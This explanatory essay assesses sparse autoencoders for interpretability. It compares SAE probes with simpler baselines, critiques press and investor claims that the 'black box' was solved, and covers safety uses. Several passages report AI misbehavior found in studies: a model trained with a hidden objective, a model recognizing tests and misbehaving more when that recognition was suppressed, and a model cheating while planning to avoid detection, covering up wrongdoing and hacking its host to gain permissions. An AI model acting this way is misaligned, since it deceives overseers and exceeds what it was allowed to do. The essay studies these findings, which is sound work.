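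A small Manifold prediction market, *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen*, was on whether researchers would publicly achieve eight of the ten by 26 May 2025, on any model roughly as good as Claude 3 Sonnet. The probability was 16% at one point during trading, and the market resolved to no on 2 June. Its creator presumed that the answer was no and allowed a short time for objections. Since three of the ten had already happened, a yes would have needed five of the seven harder ones within a year. The result shows that SAEs did not transform the field that quickly, but not whether researchers managed one or two of the seven.

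### SAE probes against simpler ones

In February 2025, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) made the comparison that Casper had asked for, for detection rather than editing. It tested whether SAE features make it easier to tell from a model's activations whether something is true of a text. It used 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page, whether an athlete plays basketball, whether a tweet is happy and whether one sentence logically follows from another.

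The usual tool for this is a linear probe, a classifier trained on the model's raw activations. An SAE probe is the same kind of classifier, trained on feature strengths instead. It has no extra information, because the encoder calculates the features from the same activations and loses some of the information in them. But it might still learn better, because if one feature already means "basketball", a classifier could find the right rule from very few examples, while an ordinary probe might pick up accidental patterns among thousands of numbers. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore concentrated on difficult conditions, where this advantage should be largest.

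For each task, they ranked the features by

|average strength on "yes" examples − average strength on "no" examples|

They kept the top 16 or 128 features and trained a logistic regression on them, a standard linear probe. They compared it with five methods applied to the raw activations: logistic regression, logistic regression after compressing the data, a nearest-neighbor method, decision trees and a small neural network. They scored each probe by its AUC, the chance that it rates a random "yes" example above a random "no" example. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect probe gets 1.

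It is easy to make a new method look good by trying many versions and reporting whichever does best on the test. To prevent this, Kantamneni and colleagues imagined a researcher who picks the best of several methods on practice data and then uses it on new data. They compared the results of a researcher who had only the five standard methods with those of one who also had SAE probes. Where the practice data were deliberately unrepresentative, they compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression. On Gemma 2 9B, the results were:

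| Condition | What the researchers did | Effect of using SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Up to 1,024 examples, balanced between yes and no | Slightly worse on average |
| Few examples | Between 2 and 1,024 training examples | No average improvement |
| Unbalanced examples | Between 5% and 95% "yes" | No average improvement |
| Wrong labels | Up to half of the training labels flipped at random | No average improvement |
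| Changed inputs | Eight tasks with altered test texts, such as translations | Often worse |

SAE probes won on practice data in 14 of 113 tasks under normal conditions and in up to 40 under difficult ones. But choosing them did not raise the average score on new data. The core results were similar on Llama 3.1 8B. Newer SAE designs seemed to do slightly better than older ones, but the difference was not statistically significant.

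The tests on changed inputs are the most relevant to a safety monitor, which has to work in situations its designers didn't foresee. One task was to detect the phrase "living room". A single SAE feature did this almost perfectly in English, with an AUC of 0.99, but the AUC fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the texts into French, because the feature didn't respond to the French phrase. Not every feature has this weakness, since Anthropic had reported many that respond to the same concept in several languages. But a monitor built on a feature that does would miss a problem once the conversation changed language, and its designers couldn't tell this from the feature's English label.

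### How early successes disappeared

Kantamneni and colleagues had hoped that SAEs would outperform other methods, and several times SAEs seemed to. One feature seemed to respond to ungrammatical sentences but disagreed with the labels in a well-known grammar dataset. Many of the sentences labeled grammatical turned out to be ungrammatical, and three language models, voting on 1,000 examples, disagreed with about 25% of the labels. It seemed that only an SAE could have revealed this, but the team then found that an ordinary logistic regression flagged the same kind of sentence.

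The same thing happened with a dataset for telling human writing from ChatGPT's. A feature that mostly responded to punctuation did surprisingly well, which led the team to notice that the AI texts usually ended in a period and the human ones in a space. But an ordinary probe, run over 2.8 million tokens of other text, was also most active on punctuation. SAEs did keep one advantage in the grammar case, where the single feature was more accurate than logistic regression on the mislabeled examples, though the two were about equally accurate overall.

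A third case explains a conflict with Anthropic's results. In October 2024, Anthropic researchers reported that SAE-based classifiers slightly outperformed ordinary ones on one dataset. Their SAE classifier used the highest value that each feature reached anywhere in the text. They did the same for their standard probe, but this works poorly on raw activations because a single neuron's maximum means little. Kantamneni and colleagues had looked only at the last token. When they switched to the highest values for their SAE probes, the share of tasks on which SAE probes outperformed standard ones rose from 2.2% to 19.6%, but their standard probes still used only the last token. With a better standard probe that learned which tokens to focus on, the SAE share fell to 8.7%.

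Kantamneni and colleagues wrote that even their own early conclusions in favor of SAEs "were later overturned when proper baselines were considered". This is probably the paper's most useful lesson, because nobody had been dishonest. When a method produces readable labels, a finding seems to depend on them, and people then have little reason to check whether a cruder method would have found it too.

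The paper used the layer at which the standard methods did best, which may have favored them slightly. It also acknowledges that even features that exactly matched a model's true concepts might help a probe only a little, so a poor result doesn't prove that the features are wrong. It mentions one study in which SAE probes beat standard ones on safety-related data, though that study let the standard probes read only a single token. Google DeepMind's interpretability team lowered the priority of SAE research after running its own probing experiment.

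### Deception and reasoning in 2026

*Beyond Liars' Bench*, a July 2026 study of lie detection, comes closer to testing the claim about deception than the tasks described above, none of which involved detecting lies. It compared probes on the raw activations of Gemma 2 27B with probes on SAE features from the same layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model. On most datasets, the SAE features did about as well as the raw activations or slightly worse. They improved some probes in one setting, where the model was under pressure involving harm, apparently by separating deception from other safety-related signals.

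This result is partly favorable to SAEs, because the features preserved most of the information about deception that a monitor needs. But a company that wants to detect deception can train a probe on the raw activations without first training an SAE, and would usually get a detector at least as good. The comparison covers one model and one layer, so a better SAE or a different layer could change the result.

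Another 2026 study, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, casts doubt on how people choose features for abstract behaviors. Ma, Liang and colleagues looked at features that seemed to represent reasoning because they were more active on reasoning text than on other text. They inserted a few words associated with each feature into ordinary text that contained no reasoning. Across 22 combinations of models, layers and datasets, this activated 45% to 90% of the features.

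Ma and colleagues suggest that the sparsity penalty may be partly responsible. A behavior like reasoning can take many forms, which are hard to represent with a few features, whereas the words that tend to accompany it are easy to represent. Anthropic had found many of its safety-relevant features by contrasting sets of prompts in a similar way. Ma and colleagues did not test deception, but the same problem could easily arise with it. A feature that appears to detect lying might respond to words like "secret" and "trust", and it would then miss a lie that didn't use them.

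### Finding problems that nobody had named

SAEs do better when researchers don't know in advance what they are looking for. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that this explains most of the disagreement about SAEs. In the tests that went badly, such as probing and steering, researchers chose a concept and used the SAE to detect or produce it. Other methods are good at this, since people can describe the concept in a prompt or collect examples of it. In the tests that went well, researchers were looking for unknown concepts, such as what distinguishes two sets of texts or what a model represents during a task, and the SAE gave them a long list of readable candidates.

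One example is finding out which headlines get more clicks. Movva and other researchers trained an SAE on numerical representations of headlines, picked the features that predicted engagement and had a language model describe them. They used the descriptions as hypotheses, such as that headlines expressing surprise get more clicks. This method produced more hypotheses that were statistically significant than asking a language model directly or using older methods of text analysis, and human raters found them more helpful. With a similar approach, researchers found unsafe patterns in data on which chatbot answers people prefer, including that people often preferred toxic answers.

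Peng and colleagues also explain why unreliable features are less of a problem here. If a feature leads researchers to suspect that surprise matters, they can label the headlines for surprise and test the hypothesis without the SAE. A feature that misses half of the surprising headlines may still point them to the right idea, but a monitor using the same feature would miss half of the cases it was installed to catch.

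The distinction isn't perfect, and Peng and colleagues don't rule out that SAEs will become competitive on known concepts. They also acknowledge that someone could accept the distinction and still think that acting on known concepts matters most. This is a problem for safety because deception, the main example in Anthropic's post, is a known concept. People can already name it and produce examples, so detecting it is among the tasks on which SAEs have shown little or no advantage.

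Checking a model for hidden problems fits the argument much better. In March 2025, Anthropic researchers reported an auditing game in which they had trained a model to have a secret objective, which was to do whatever it predicted would score well with reward models, the systems that grade a model's answers during training. Four teams who did not know the objective then investigated the model. Three identified the objective using SAEs, attempts to provoke revealing behavior and searches through the training data. The fourth team, which could only talk to the model, failed.

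The game shows that SAEs can be part of a successful investigation. It doesn't show how much they contributed, because the losing team lacked the training data as well as the model's internals. A fair test would compare teams that differ only in whether they have an SAE. The problem in the game was also planted and had a definite answer, so the teams, unlike real auditors, knew there was something to find.

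Anthropic then used related methods on models before releasing them. Its *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, a safety report on a model from September 2025, compares the model's internal representations at different points in training. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reports that features for concepts such as "fake or suspicious content" grew stronger during training. These features were active when the model read emails designed to tempt it into blackmail, which suggests that it represented the situation as artificial. When the researchers suppressed them, the model mentioned being tested much less often and sometimes misbehaved more.

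This is probably the best example so far of what the "test set for safety" was meant to do. A model that behaves well because it recognizes a test will look safe in every ordinary test. The comparison pointed to this cause, which the model's good behavior did not reveal. Suppressing features can also damage a model in other ways, so the extra misbehavior may not all come from the model no longer recognizing the test. Even so, the result gave Anthropic a good reason to trust its behavioral tests less.

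The practice has since become routine at the company. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, describes large-scale monitoring of internal activations during reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model is rewarded for good results. It also analyzes features for "transgressive action" and cases in which the model covered up wrongdoing. SAEs were one of several tools in this work, which Anthropic repeated for Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic's continued use of SAEs is some evidence that they help, though weaker evidence than a comparison with the alternatives would be.

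SAEs now have an alternative for this purpose too. In 2026, Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* introduced a method for training Claude to explain its own activations in ordinary sentences. When Claude Mythos Preview cheated on a training task, these explanations indicated that it was considering how to avoid detection. They also helped researchers find the training data that had made an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answer some English questions in other languages. Work on SAEs continues, and in June 2026 Anthropic published early results on a variant that averages over whole turns of a conversation instead of treating each token separately.

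## How news reports and online commentators described the results

Anyone who runs a language model on their own computer can print out every activation, but they can't read what the activations mean. Anthropic's May 2024 post said that "opening the black box doesn't necessarily help", because the inside is a long list of numbers without a clear meaning. SAEs made some of the activations readable. Calling a model a black box suggests that the hard part is getting inside, and that a model is either fully understood or not understood at all, when understanding can improve gradually. The metaphor therefore pushed even careful writers toward a larger claim than the papers made.

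### The reports of May 2024

Perrigo (2024) covered Anthropic's announcement for *Time* on the day it came out, under the headline "No One Truly Knows How AI Systems Work. A New Discovery Could Change That". The article described the work as "a breakthrough toward solving this problem" and presented the breakthrough as something Anthropic had announced. However, the company's post doesn't use the word "breakthrough". It used the phrases "a significant advance" and "an important milestone". The word may have come up in the interviews.

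Time also reported most of the work's limitations. Perrigo wrote that the millions of features found were far fewer than the true number, and that finding them all would take more computing power than training Claude, which Perrigo said had cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. The article added that nobody yet knew whether the safety-related features could reliably make a model safer. After mentioning the millions of features and some worrying examples, however, Perrigo overstated the results by writing that suppressing "each of these collections of neurons" changed the model's behavior. Templeton and colleagues had steered only a selection of features, and in most of their safety examples they turned the feature up rather than suppressing it.

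The people Perrigo quoted were mostly careful. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company was "starting to make progress" on something like an X-ray or MRI of a model. Olah said that really understanding these systems would require a lot of progress. He also said that interpretability's connection to safety had once seemed far off, and "I think that's no longer true". According to the paper published that day, the research had not shown that any features were useful for safety. The two statements are compatible, because interpretability can be connected to safety before any feature has proved useful for it, but few readers of *Time* would have noticed the difference.

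The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI interpretability research shines a light into the black box* was more restrained, and a subheading compared the light to a candle. The article quoted in full Anthropic's passage on incompleteness and cost. Its biggest overstatement, "Each feature represents a concept that the model has learned," is easy to miss because it reads like a definition. Nobody had shown this. The researchers had inspected only small samples of the features, which were easier to interpret than neurons on average.

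Gizmodo reported none of the limits. It wrongly said that Anthropic had designed the paper to explain why Claude chooses some subjects over others. It also said that decoding one feature had led the team to others, though an SAE learns all its features together and people label them afterwards. The article's strongest line came from Steven Levy's report in *Wired*, which called the millions of features "a sort of Rosetta Stone to decode Claude's neural net". Unlike the Rosetta Stone, which helped scholars read other Egyptian texts, a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge doesn't help anyone read the features that the SAE failed to find. But unlike the other two articles, Gizmodo's warned that a for-profit company might have business reasons for presenting its research as it did.

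Anthropic's post listed four limits near the end, and the three articles passed on different numbers of them:

| Report | Strongest wording | Most concepts still missing | Full set too expensive | Circuits still unknown | Safety use unproven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | "a breakthrough toward solving this problem" | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| The Decoder | "Each feature represents a concept" | Yes | Yes | No | No |
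| Gizmodo | "a sort of Rosetta Stone" (from *Wired*) | No | No | No | No |

None of the three articles mentioned that researchers still had to find the circuits through which the model uses its features to reach an answer. This was probably the worst omission, because all three presented the research as helping to explain a black box, and a list of active concepts doesn't explain how the model reached its answer.

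None of the three quoted a researcher from outside Anthropic either. An outsider might have asked whether simpler methods could do the same. On the forum LessWrong, one commenter argued that much simpler and cheaper experiments had already shown, at least as convincingly, that models have directions for abstract concepts, but expected that Anthropic's paper might get more buzz anyway. Casper had published a list of harder tests more than two weeks before the announcement, and journalists could have drawn questions from it.

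Shorter reports added small errors. VentureBeat quoted the line about the "first ever detailed look" inside a production model but attributed it to the new paper instead of the company's post, which was likely to make readers trust it more. However, the reporter judged only that the team had made the model more intelligible "to at least a very small degree". GZERO Media wrote that the researchers "claim they've had a breakthrough" and put the number of features at 10 million, although the post had said only "millions".

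The New York Times article, in which Olah said the scariest obstacle was no longer a roadblock, also discussed the work's limitations. Casper suspected that Anthropic had arranged for the article to appear alongside the paper, but praised the article's "helpful critical commentary on limitations".

Anthropic itself made the largest claims in May 2024, that this was the first look inside and that the company had identified millions of concepts, and reporters repeated them without checking. Reporters also added the word "breakthrough" and the comparison to the Rosetta Stone, and often left out the limits that would have put both in proportion. The headlines were, on the whole, less of a problem, since phrases like "Could Change That" and "shines a light" are vague but defensible.

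The claims became stronger again when others retold the news. On 20 June, the technology blog ArnoldIT summarized Perrigo's article in *Can Anthropic Break Into the AI Black Box?* (2024). *Time* had described a breakthrough "toward solving" the problem, but the blog wrote that Anthropic "may have found the solution". It added that the method would be perfect for congressional hearings if it worked out.

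### Coverage of OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's more guarded announcement in June didn't always lead to more guarded headlines, which suggests that journalists were not only passing on what companies told them. The Decoder's headline, *OpenAI's new method shows how GPT-4 "thinks" in human-understandable concepts*, comes close to contradicting OpenAI's opening admission that people can't yet make sense of a model's internal activity.

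The exaggeration was almost entirely in that headline, and the article under it was much more careful. It said that each feature "ideally" matches a concept and that, "the theory goes", people could then work out how GPT-4 thinks. It also reported that many features were hard to understand or became active on unrelated text, that the SAE did not reproduce everything GPT-4 can do, and that a full set might need billions or trillions of features.

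Tom's Guide's *Nobody knows how ChatGPT thinks* had a more cautious headline, which said only that OpenAI considered itself closer to solving the mystery. The text was less cautious, telling readers that, according to the researchers, the 16 million features reveal what the model is "thinking" about, whereas OpenAI had only hoped that people could interpret them. But it also reported that researchers had no good way to check their interpretations. It added that finding features was just one step because nobody yet knew how the model used them, a limit that the three articles on Anthropic left out.

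In August, Axios' *Shedding light on AI's black box* (2024) compared work from all three companies. It opened with the claim that scientists "are opening generative AI's black box", then explained that the Anthropic and OpenAI papers covered only part of each model and a fraction of its concepts. It presented Gemma Scope as an attempt to cover more of the model by including every layer.

Axios also interviewed people outside the three companies. Marissa Connor, a machine learning researcher at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, explained why people need to know the reasons for a model's output in fields such as medical diagnosis. Peter Lee, the president of Microsoft Research, compared language models to biology, where scientists know the chemistry of DNA and can describe how animals behave, but understand much less about what happens in between. Their comments helped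 explain why it matters that models are poorly understood, but Axios did not quote either of them on whether SAEs were solving that problem.

*MIT Technology Review* reported on Gemma Scope on 14 November 2024 under the headline "Google DeepMind has a new way to look inside an AI's 'mind'" and the subheading "Autoencoders are letting us peer into the black box of artificial intelligence". The method was not new by then, and Lieberum and colleagues had already released Gemma Scope in July. The magazine also suggested that SAEs could make AI easier to control. That was a reasonable hope until late October, when Anthropic published its mixed results on steering.

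### Enthusiasts and sceptics online

Online commentators had been excited since the first Anthropic paper. On 8 October 2023, Willison (2023) wrote in *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* that Anthropic "appear to have made a major breakthrough". That was a strong description of results from a one-layer model, though "appear" softened it. In a note on the May 2024 paper by Templeton and colleagues, Willison called it "big advances" and referred to "millions of understandable features", which is accurate only if the features nobody had looked at were understandable too.

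The most detailed popular explanation was *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, which the blogger Scott Alexander published on Astral Codex Ten in November 2023. Alexander wrote that people couldn't look inside an AI at all "Until now!" and that Anthropic claimed to have looked inside one and "seen its soul". The post's tone is joking, and Alexander warned near the top that he might only barely understand the subject.

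Alexander's explanation itself was good. His example shows in a few lines why researchers preferred features to neurons. He picked feature 2663, which responds to the word "God" and makes the model more likely to continue with "bless", "forbid", "damn" or "-zilla". According to an automated description, the neuron that contributes most to this feature mainly responds to non-English text, especially accented Latin letters.

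Alexander guessed that a larger dictionary would have separate features for God and for Godzilla, and later perhaps for God in Christianity and God in Judaism. Features do often split this way. But later work on absorption contradicted the post's description of features as "nice and tidy", as did the finding that larger dictionaries also merge separate concepts.

Alexander also wrote in the post that interpreting a model like GPT-4 might take a second AI of about the same size. Yet another AI would then have to interpret the millions of features, and if it was as capable as GPT-4, it might itself be plotting against people and give false answers. None of the three later news articles on Anthropic's 2024 paper mentioned this problem.

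One viral post simplified the results much more, claiming that interpretability would be solved and that AI models were on course to be safe. Casper linked to it and blamed it directly on the way Anthropic presented its research. Casper wrote this on the day the May paper appeared and listed the post separately from that day's coverage, so the post was probably a response to the earlier results. If so, one of the boldest claims of the period was circulating when the best evidence still came from small models.

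Some commentators were sceptical in 2023 as well. In the forum debate *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, one participant wrote that current work seemed "very far from being useful" and explained little of why models perform as well as they do. The participant had seen the dictionary learning results and considered them good news, but still held this view.

Many of the reactions on LessWrong to the 2024 paper were similarly mixed. Two days after it came out, Burget (2024) wrote in *Quick Thoughts on Scaling Monosemanticity* that it contained few innovations. Burget welcomed the news that existing techniques had worked on a larger model, but added that "none of the old challenges have gone away". For example, researchers would have to repeat the work 100 times to cover a model with 100 layers.

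Burget had also found some individual features odd. One that the paper associated with Rwanda did not respond to the word "Rwanda". Feature absorption, which Chanin and colleagues described later that year, may explain this. Burget thought the features were still too crude to show how a model understands the person it is talking to. A colleague has a sense of someone's strengths, weaknesses and current mood, but the most anyone could say about Claude was that about 300 features were active, including ones for openness and honesty.

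Joseph Bloom, an interpretability researcher, agreed with some of this but thought it unproductive to criticize the paper for not proving that interpretability was useful, since its purpose was to test the method at scale. Bloom compared the cost to that of sequencing the human genome, which was also too expensive for any one group. The comparison is encouraging but imperfect, because geneticists knew what a complete genome would consist of, while SAE researchers have no equivalent definition for a complete set of features.

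Robert AIZI (2024), in *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, praised the paper, especially its feature for bugs in code, but worried about naming features after the text that activates them most strongly. Anthropic's steering tests in October supported this concern, as several features had effects that their names did not suggest. *Easily Interpretable Summary of New Interpretability Paper*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, described the work as scaling up earlier findings from smaller models.

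Some readers outside AI companies objected to the safety argument. In *Interpreting LLMs by Anthropic* (2024), the UCSF NeuroAI Lab called Golden Gate Claude fascinating but pointed out that someone could steer a model to favor a particular politician. Anthropic had partly anticipated this in its post, which said that Claude's users can't manipulate its features and that people with full access to a model have simpler ways to remove its safeguards. The lab was mainly concerned about a company manipulating its own model, which Anthropic's answer doesn't cover. But such a company could use a hidden prompt instead, which would probably work better. The lab also thought the paper had presented the technique as very important for guaranteeing safety, but the paper's claims were much weaker.

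One commenter on Casper's post thought eye-catching results were important for building excitement about interpretability research. Another replied that the buzz on Twitter "systematically overrates" the paper's results and their importance, which seemed especially bad in a field that aims to detect subtle and dangerous failures. Both are probably right, and the excitement that eye-catching results create may help explain why the paper was overrated.

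SAEs did change the mind of at least one established critic of interpretability. The critic had doubted that researchers could ever list a model's features. In a later review of these arguments, the critic admitted to having been "too confident", partly because friends had tried similar ideas without success. The remaining doubts were substantial:

- An SAE that explains 65% of the variance would give a very poor copy of the model. OpenAI's test on GPT-4 points the same way.
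- Anthropic had used its SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet rather than the larger Claude 3 Opus, because of the cost, though the largest models are the ones that matter most for safety.
- A model might behave badly only when it sees a hidden trigger. If researchers train the SAE on text without the trigger, they may find no feature for the bad behavior. The critic conceded that this example might be slightly unfair.

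The critic, who also teaches courses on AI safety, had noticed that even rough introductions to interpretability interested students more than carefully prepared sessions on risks and solutions. Journalists may have noticed the same in their readers, since a chatbot that described itself as a bridge makes a more interesting story than benchmark results.

### The black box after 2024

In May 2024, VentureBeat used the subheading "Breaking into the black box." Ten months later, when Anthropic published its circuit tracing research, VentureBeat wrote that language models had "primarily functioned as 'black boxes'" and that new techniques were revealing how they make decisions. The two descriptions are consistent if the earlier advance was small, but someone who read only the second article would not have known about it.

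*Fortune* made the breakthrough seem even more sudden to business readers. In *Anthropic makes a breakthrough in opening AI’s ‘black box’*, Kahn (2025) wrote that Anthropic's researchers said they had made a "fundamental breakthrough" in understanding exactly how these models work. According to Kahn, earlier methods had studied single neurons or small clusters of them, or removed parts of the model to see what changed, while the new tool worked with interpretable features. This history leaves out SAEs, which had already been producing interpretable features for more than a year. The 2025 work added a way to trace how the features affect one another.

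The boldest claim in the *Fortune* article came from Joshua Batson, a researcher at Anthropic, who said that the method let researchers "trace the entire reasoning process" through the model's layers. Kahn, the journalist, listed the drawbacks further down: the tool only approximates the model, it doesn't capture how the model shifts its attention between parts of a prompt, and an expert needs several hours to analyze a prompt of a few dozen words.

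Batson predicted that within a year or two people would know more about how these models think than about how people think. The two years end in March 2027, but the prediction will be hard to judge even then, because nobody has a scale for comparing the two kinds of knowledge. Batson does have a good reason for it, which is that researchers can run any experiment they like on a model but not on a person.

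*Time* handled the history better. Perrigo's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* reminded readers of the Golden Gate Bridge feature and presented circuits as the next step, so it described the new work as revealing how models think "in more depth than ever before" rather than for the first time. It also described well an experiment in which researchers gave Claude a line of verse ending in "grab it" and Claude wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". The researchers could see from its features that Claude had planned the word before it began the line. When they suppressed "rabbit", the line ended in "habit", and when they suppressed a feature for the rhyme, it ended in "jaguar".

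Perrigo also wrote that researchers could now watch the model's features and circuits "in perfect HD", with every computational step "laid bare". Later in the same article, Anthropic says that its method "only captures a fraction of the total computation" even on short, simple prompts. Perrigo's description again confuses seeing a model's computation with understanding it, since researchers can see every step as numbers but can explain only some of them. As in May 2024, neither *Time* nor *Fortune* quoted an independent researcher on the results.

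Others presented circuit tracing as a first look inside a model. IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box* said that researchers were watching a model's processes "for the first time" and "in real time", though the analysis took hours per prompt. Pastor ended the headline of *AI Models Have Always Been a Big Black Box* with "Until Now", a phrase Alexander had used about the one-layer model in 2023.

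Each of these claims to be first had some basis. Researchers found readable features in a small model in 2023 and in a commercial one in 2024, and in 2025 they traced some of the connections between features. Each result depended on the one before. But they couldn't all be the first to open the black box, and readers who remembered the earlier headlines had reason to wonder what went wrong with them.

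In January 2026, MIT Technology Review Italia included mechanistic interpretability in its *10 Breakthrough Technologies 2026*, explaining that new techniques were letting researchers glimpse the inner workings of models. In June, an online discussion titled *LLMs are not the black box you were promised* dealt partly with the Dallas experiment, in which Claude had linked Dallas to Texas and Texas to Austin. One commenter thought that getting from Dallas to Austin required no reasoning, and another replied that only some animals could manage a chain that long. They agreed on the steps but not on whether to call them reasoning, and more interpretability research may not settle that disagreement.

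Alexander returned to the subject in 2026 in *The Story So Far*, a post on Astral Codex Ten. He wrote that "spirits were high" after the 2023 results, but that by 2024 and 2025 the clarity "had dissolved". Different teams got different features from the same model, features turned out to be vaguer than they had seemed, and attempts to use them for tasks such as lie detection generally did no better than simpler methods. A feature that people thought meant "God" might respond to any vaguely religious text, or to text with no logical connection to religion.

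Alexander's account is mostly accurate but too negative in places. SAEs found interpretable features in Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-4 and Gemma 2, though the features were incomplete and didn't help much. Alexander instead writes that methods which had worked on artificially simple models failed on real language models. Alexander also says SAEs are still good enough for some everyday work, and gives an example from Anthropic's safety report on Claude Mythos Preview. The model sometimes took overly aggressive actions, such as hacking the computer it was running on to give itself more permissions, and features for security risks and unsafe code were active when it did. Blocking those features made the model more aggressive, apparently because they had helped it recognize what it shouldn't do.

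## How investors told legislators that the black box problem was solved

Seven months before the news reports of May 2024, Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), told the US Senate that recent advances "have now solved" the black box problem. He made the claim in a written statement to the AI Insight Forum of 24 October 2023, one of a series of meetings at which senators heard from outside experts. Anthropic was much more modest that month, calling engineering the next big obstacle.

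Senators had reason to take the statement seriously. Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) described Andreessen as a "star guest" at the forum and someone Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, listened to.

### The letter to Biden and the evidence to the Lords

At the end of October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order with a plan for testing AI models. Andreessen Horowitz responded with an open letter, and on 3 November the engineer Colin McNamara (2023) summarized it approvingly in *Open Source AI*. The letter said that although advocates of safety guidelines often call AI models black boxes, "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue". It added that this ensured the integrity of open-source models.

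The signatories gave the letter much of its credibility. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a page from If Anyone Builds It by critics of AI development, lists Yann LeCun, who headed Meta's AI research, the programmer John Carmack and the economist Tyler Cowen. The Press Herald also lists the heads of three technology companies, Amjad Masad of Replit, Arthur Mensch of Mistral and Tobi Lütke of Shopify. A reader in the White House could reasonably assume that at least LeCun had checked a technical claim about neural networks.

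a16z then submitted the same sentence to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, which was holding an inquiry into large language models. Much of the British submission seems to be an American text with the country changed. One passage in a16z's *Andreesen Horowitz—written evidence on Large Language Models* begins with "America's AI leadership is crucial" and then turns to Britain's place as a technological beacon. The repetition doesn't show that anyone had looked at the evidence again.

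Martin Casado, a general partner at the firm, also made the claim to the Senate at a bipartisan forum, according to If Anyone Builds It.

### Why the argument needed the claim

The firm wanted governments to leave open models alone, and a familiar argument about ordinary software supports that. OpenUK, which represents open technology businesses in Britain, reminded the Lords committee that "many eyes make bugs shallow", meaning that if anyone can read a program, somebody will probably notice its faults. This argument depends on programmers being able to read the code. A language model's behavior depends mostly on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Thousands of people can inspect the weights once they are published, but none of them can interpret the numbers.

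The argument therefore carries over to AI only if the black box problem has gone away. In full, it runs roughly like this:

1. Governments want safety rules for AI partly because nobody can tell why a model does what it does.
2. Recent advances have made the reasons visible.
3. Anyone can download an open model and inspect it, so outsiders will find whatever is wrong with it.
4. Safety rules for open models are therefore unnecessary, and mainly help large companies that can afford to comply.

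The third step is partly right. Outsiders can study an open model in ways they can't study Claude or GPT-4, and much of the research that exposed the weaknesses of SAEs depended on open models such as Gemma 2. The concern about large companies doesn't depend on the second step. Casado told the Press Herald that having to report to the government would probably make new technology harder and more expensive to develop, which could be true regardless of how well anyone understands neural networks.

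But without the second step, inspection can't replace safety rules. Work by Transluce, an independent laboratory, shows what inspecting an open model still involved in late 2024, a year after the letter. Its researchers had collected statistics on which texts most strongly activated each neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, and had trained another model to summarize the results in English. When they asked Llama whether 9.9 or 9.11 was bigger, it answered 9.11. Some of the strongest activations were associated with the September 11 attacks, dates and Bible verses, where 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed the activations for dates and Bible verses, the model gave the right answer.

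Eliezer Yudkowsky, who describes the demonstration on the If Anyone Builds It page, praised it as the first time he had seen anyone directly debug a language model's thought. He also pointed out that the same fix would have been trivial in a five-line program. Open weights made the experiment possible, but specialists still needed a good deal of work to explain a single wrong answer.

Even a model whose workings were fully understood could be dangerous if misused. The House of Lords inquiry's report, *Large Language Models and Generative AI* (2024), notes that developers of open models have fewer options to recall and fix a harmful product. Microsoft and Google told the committee that powerful open models posed security risks serious enough to need more guardrails. Interpretability might help people discover that a model can assist an attacker, but it wouldn't help the developer recall a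 model that had already been released.

### What researchers replied

Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, said the statement was not a reasonable misinterpretation and that "almost any researcher in machine learning" should have known it was false. *Lies and deception*, an article on the firm's later campaign against a Californian AI bill, also quotes Nanda calling the statement "massively against the scientific consensus".

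Nanda had no professional interest in playing down interpretability. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, Nanda said that neural networks are "only kind of a black box" and compared the field to biology, which also studies systems that weren't designed to be understandable. That view is consistent with finding the investors' claim absurd, because understanding part of how a model works doesn't solve the black box problem.

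Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on SAEs, said in 2024 that the statement "we don't understand how neural networks work" was quite accurate. Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has also described working out what models are thinking as a task that is still to be done and is "of overriding importance".

If Anyone Builds It suggests a useful standard for "solved." The engineers who built Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, could have explained the full meaning of every number in it and predicted how changing that number would change its play. If Anyone Builds It puts current understanding of AI at less than a thousandth of that level, but acknowledges that this figure is not calculated. Although the fraction is a guess, the comparison is fair. Researchers learn from an SAE feature that some activity tends to go with a concept, which is much weaker knowledge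 than the engineers had of Deep Blue.

### The admissions and the missing correction

Casado later acknowledged, when pressed, that the statement wasn't true. Carmack called it "clearly incorrect" and said he hadn't proofread the letter and didn't care much about that issue. At least one of the technical signatories, then, seems to have signed without checking the claim.

*Lies and deception* calls the claim a lie, which is harder to prove than an error. Casado's admission shows that he later accepted the claim was false, but not that he knew this in 2023. Carmack's explanation points to carelessness. The aftermath is harder to excuse. According to the article, Casado still had the claim pinned on his Twitter timeline several months after retracting it, and neither he nor the firm responded to the author's request for comment.

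There is no sign that anyone corrected the official record. *If Anyone Builds It* reports that, to the best of its authors' knowledge, neither the firm nor any signatory contacted the US or UK government to correct it. The British records are consistent with this. The Lords' report of February 2024 lists one submission from Andreessen Horowitz, but two or more from several other organizations. The later letters on *Large language models*, the inquiry's page on the UK Parliament website, are between the committee's chair and the government. A private letter could still exist, and one to the White House would be harder to trace.

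The firm had ways to reach the senators. Casado interviewed Senator Young about the AI Insight Forum for an event, and a16z published the transcript.

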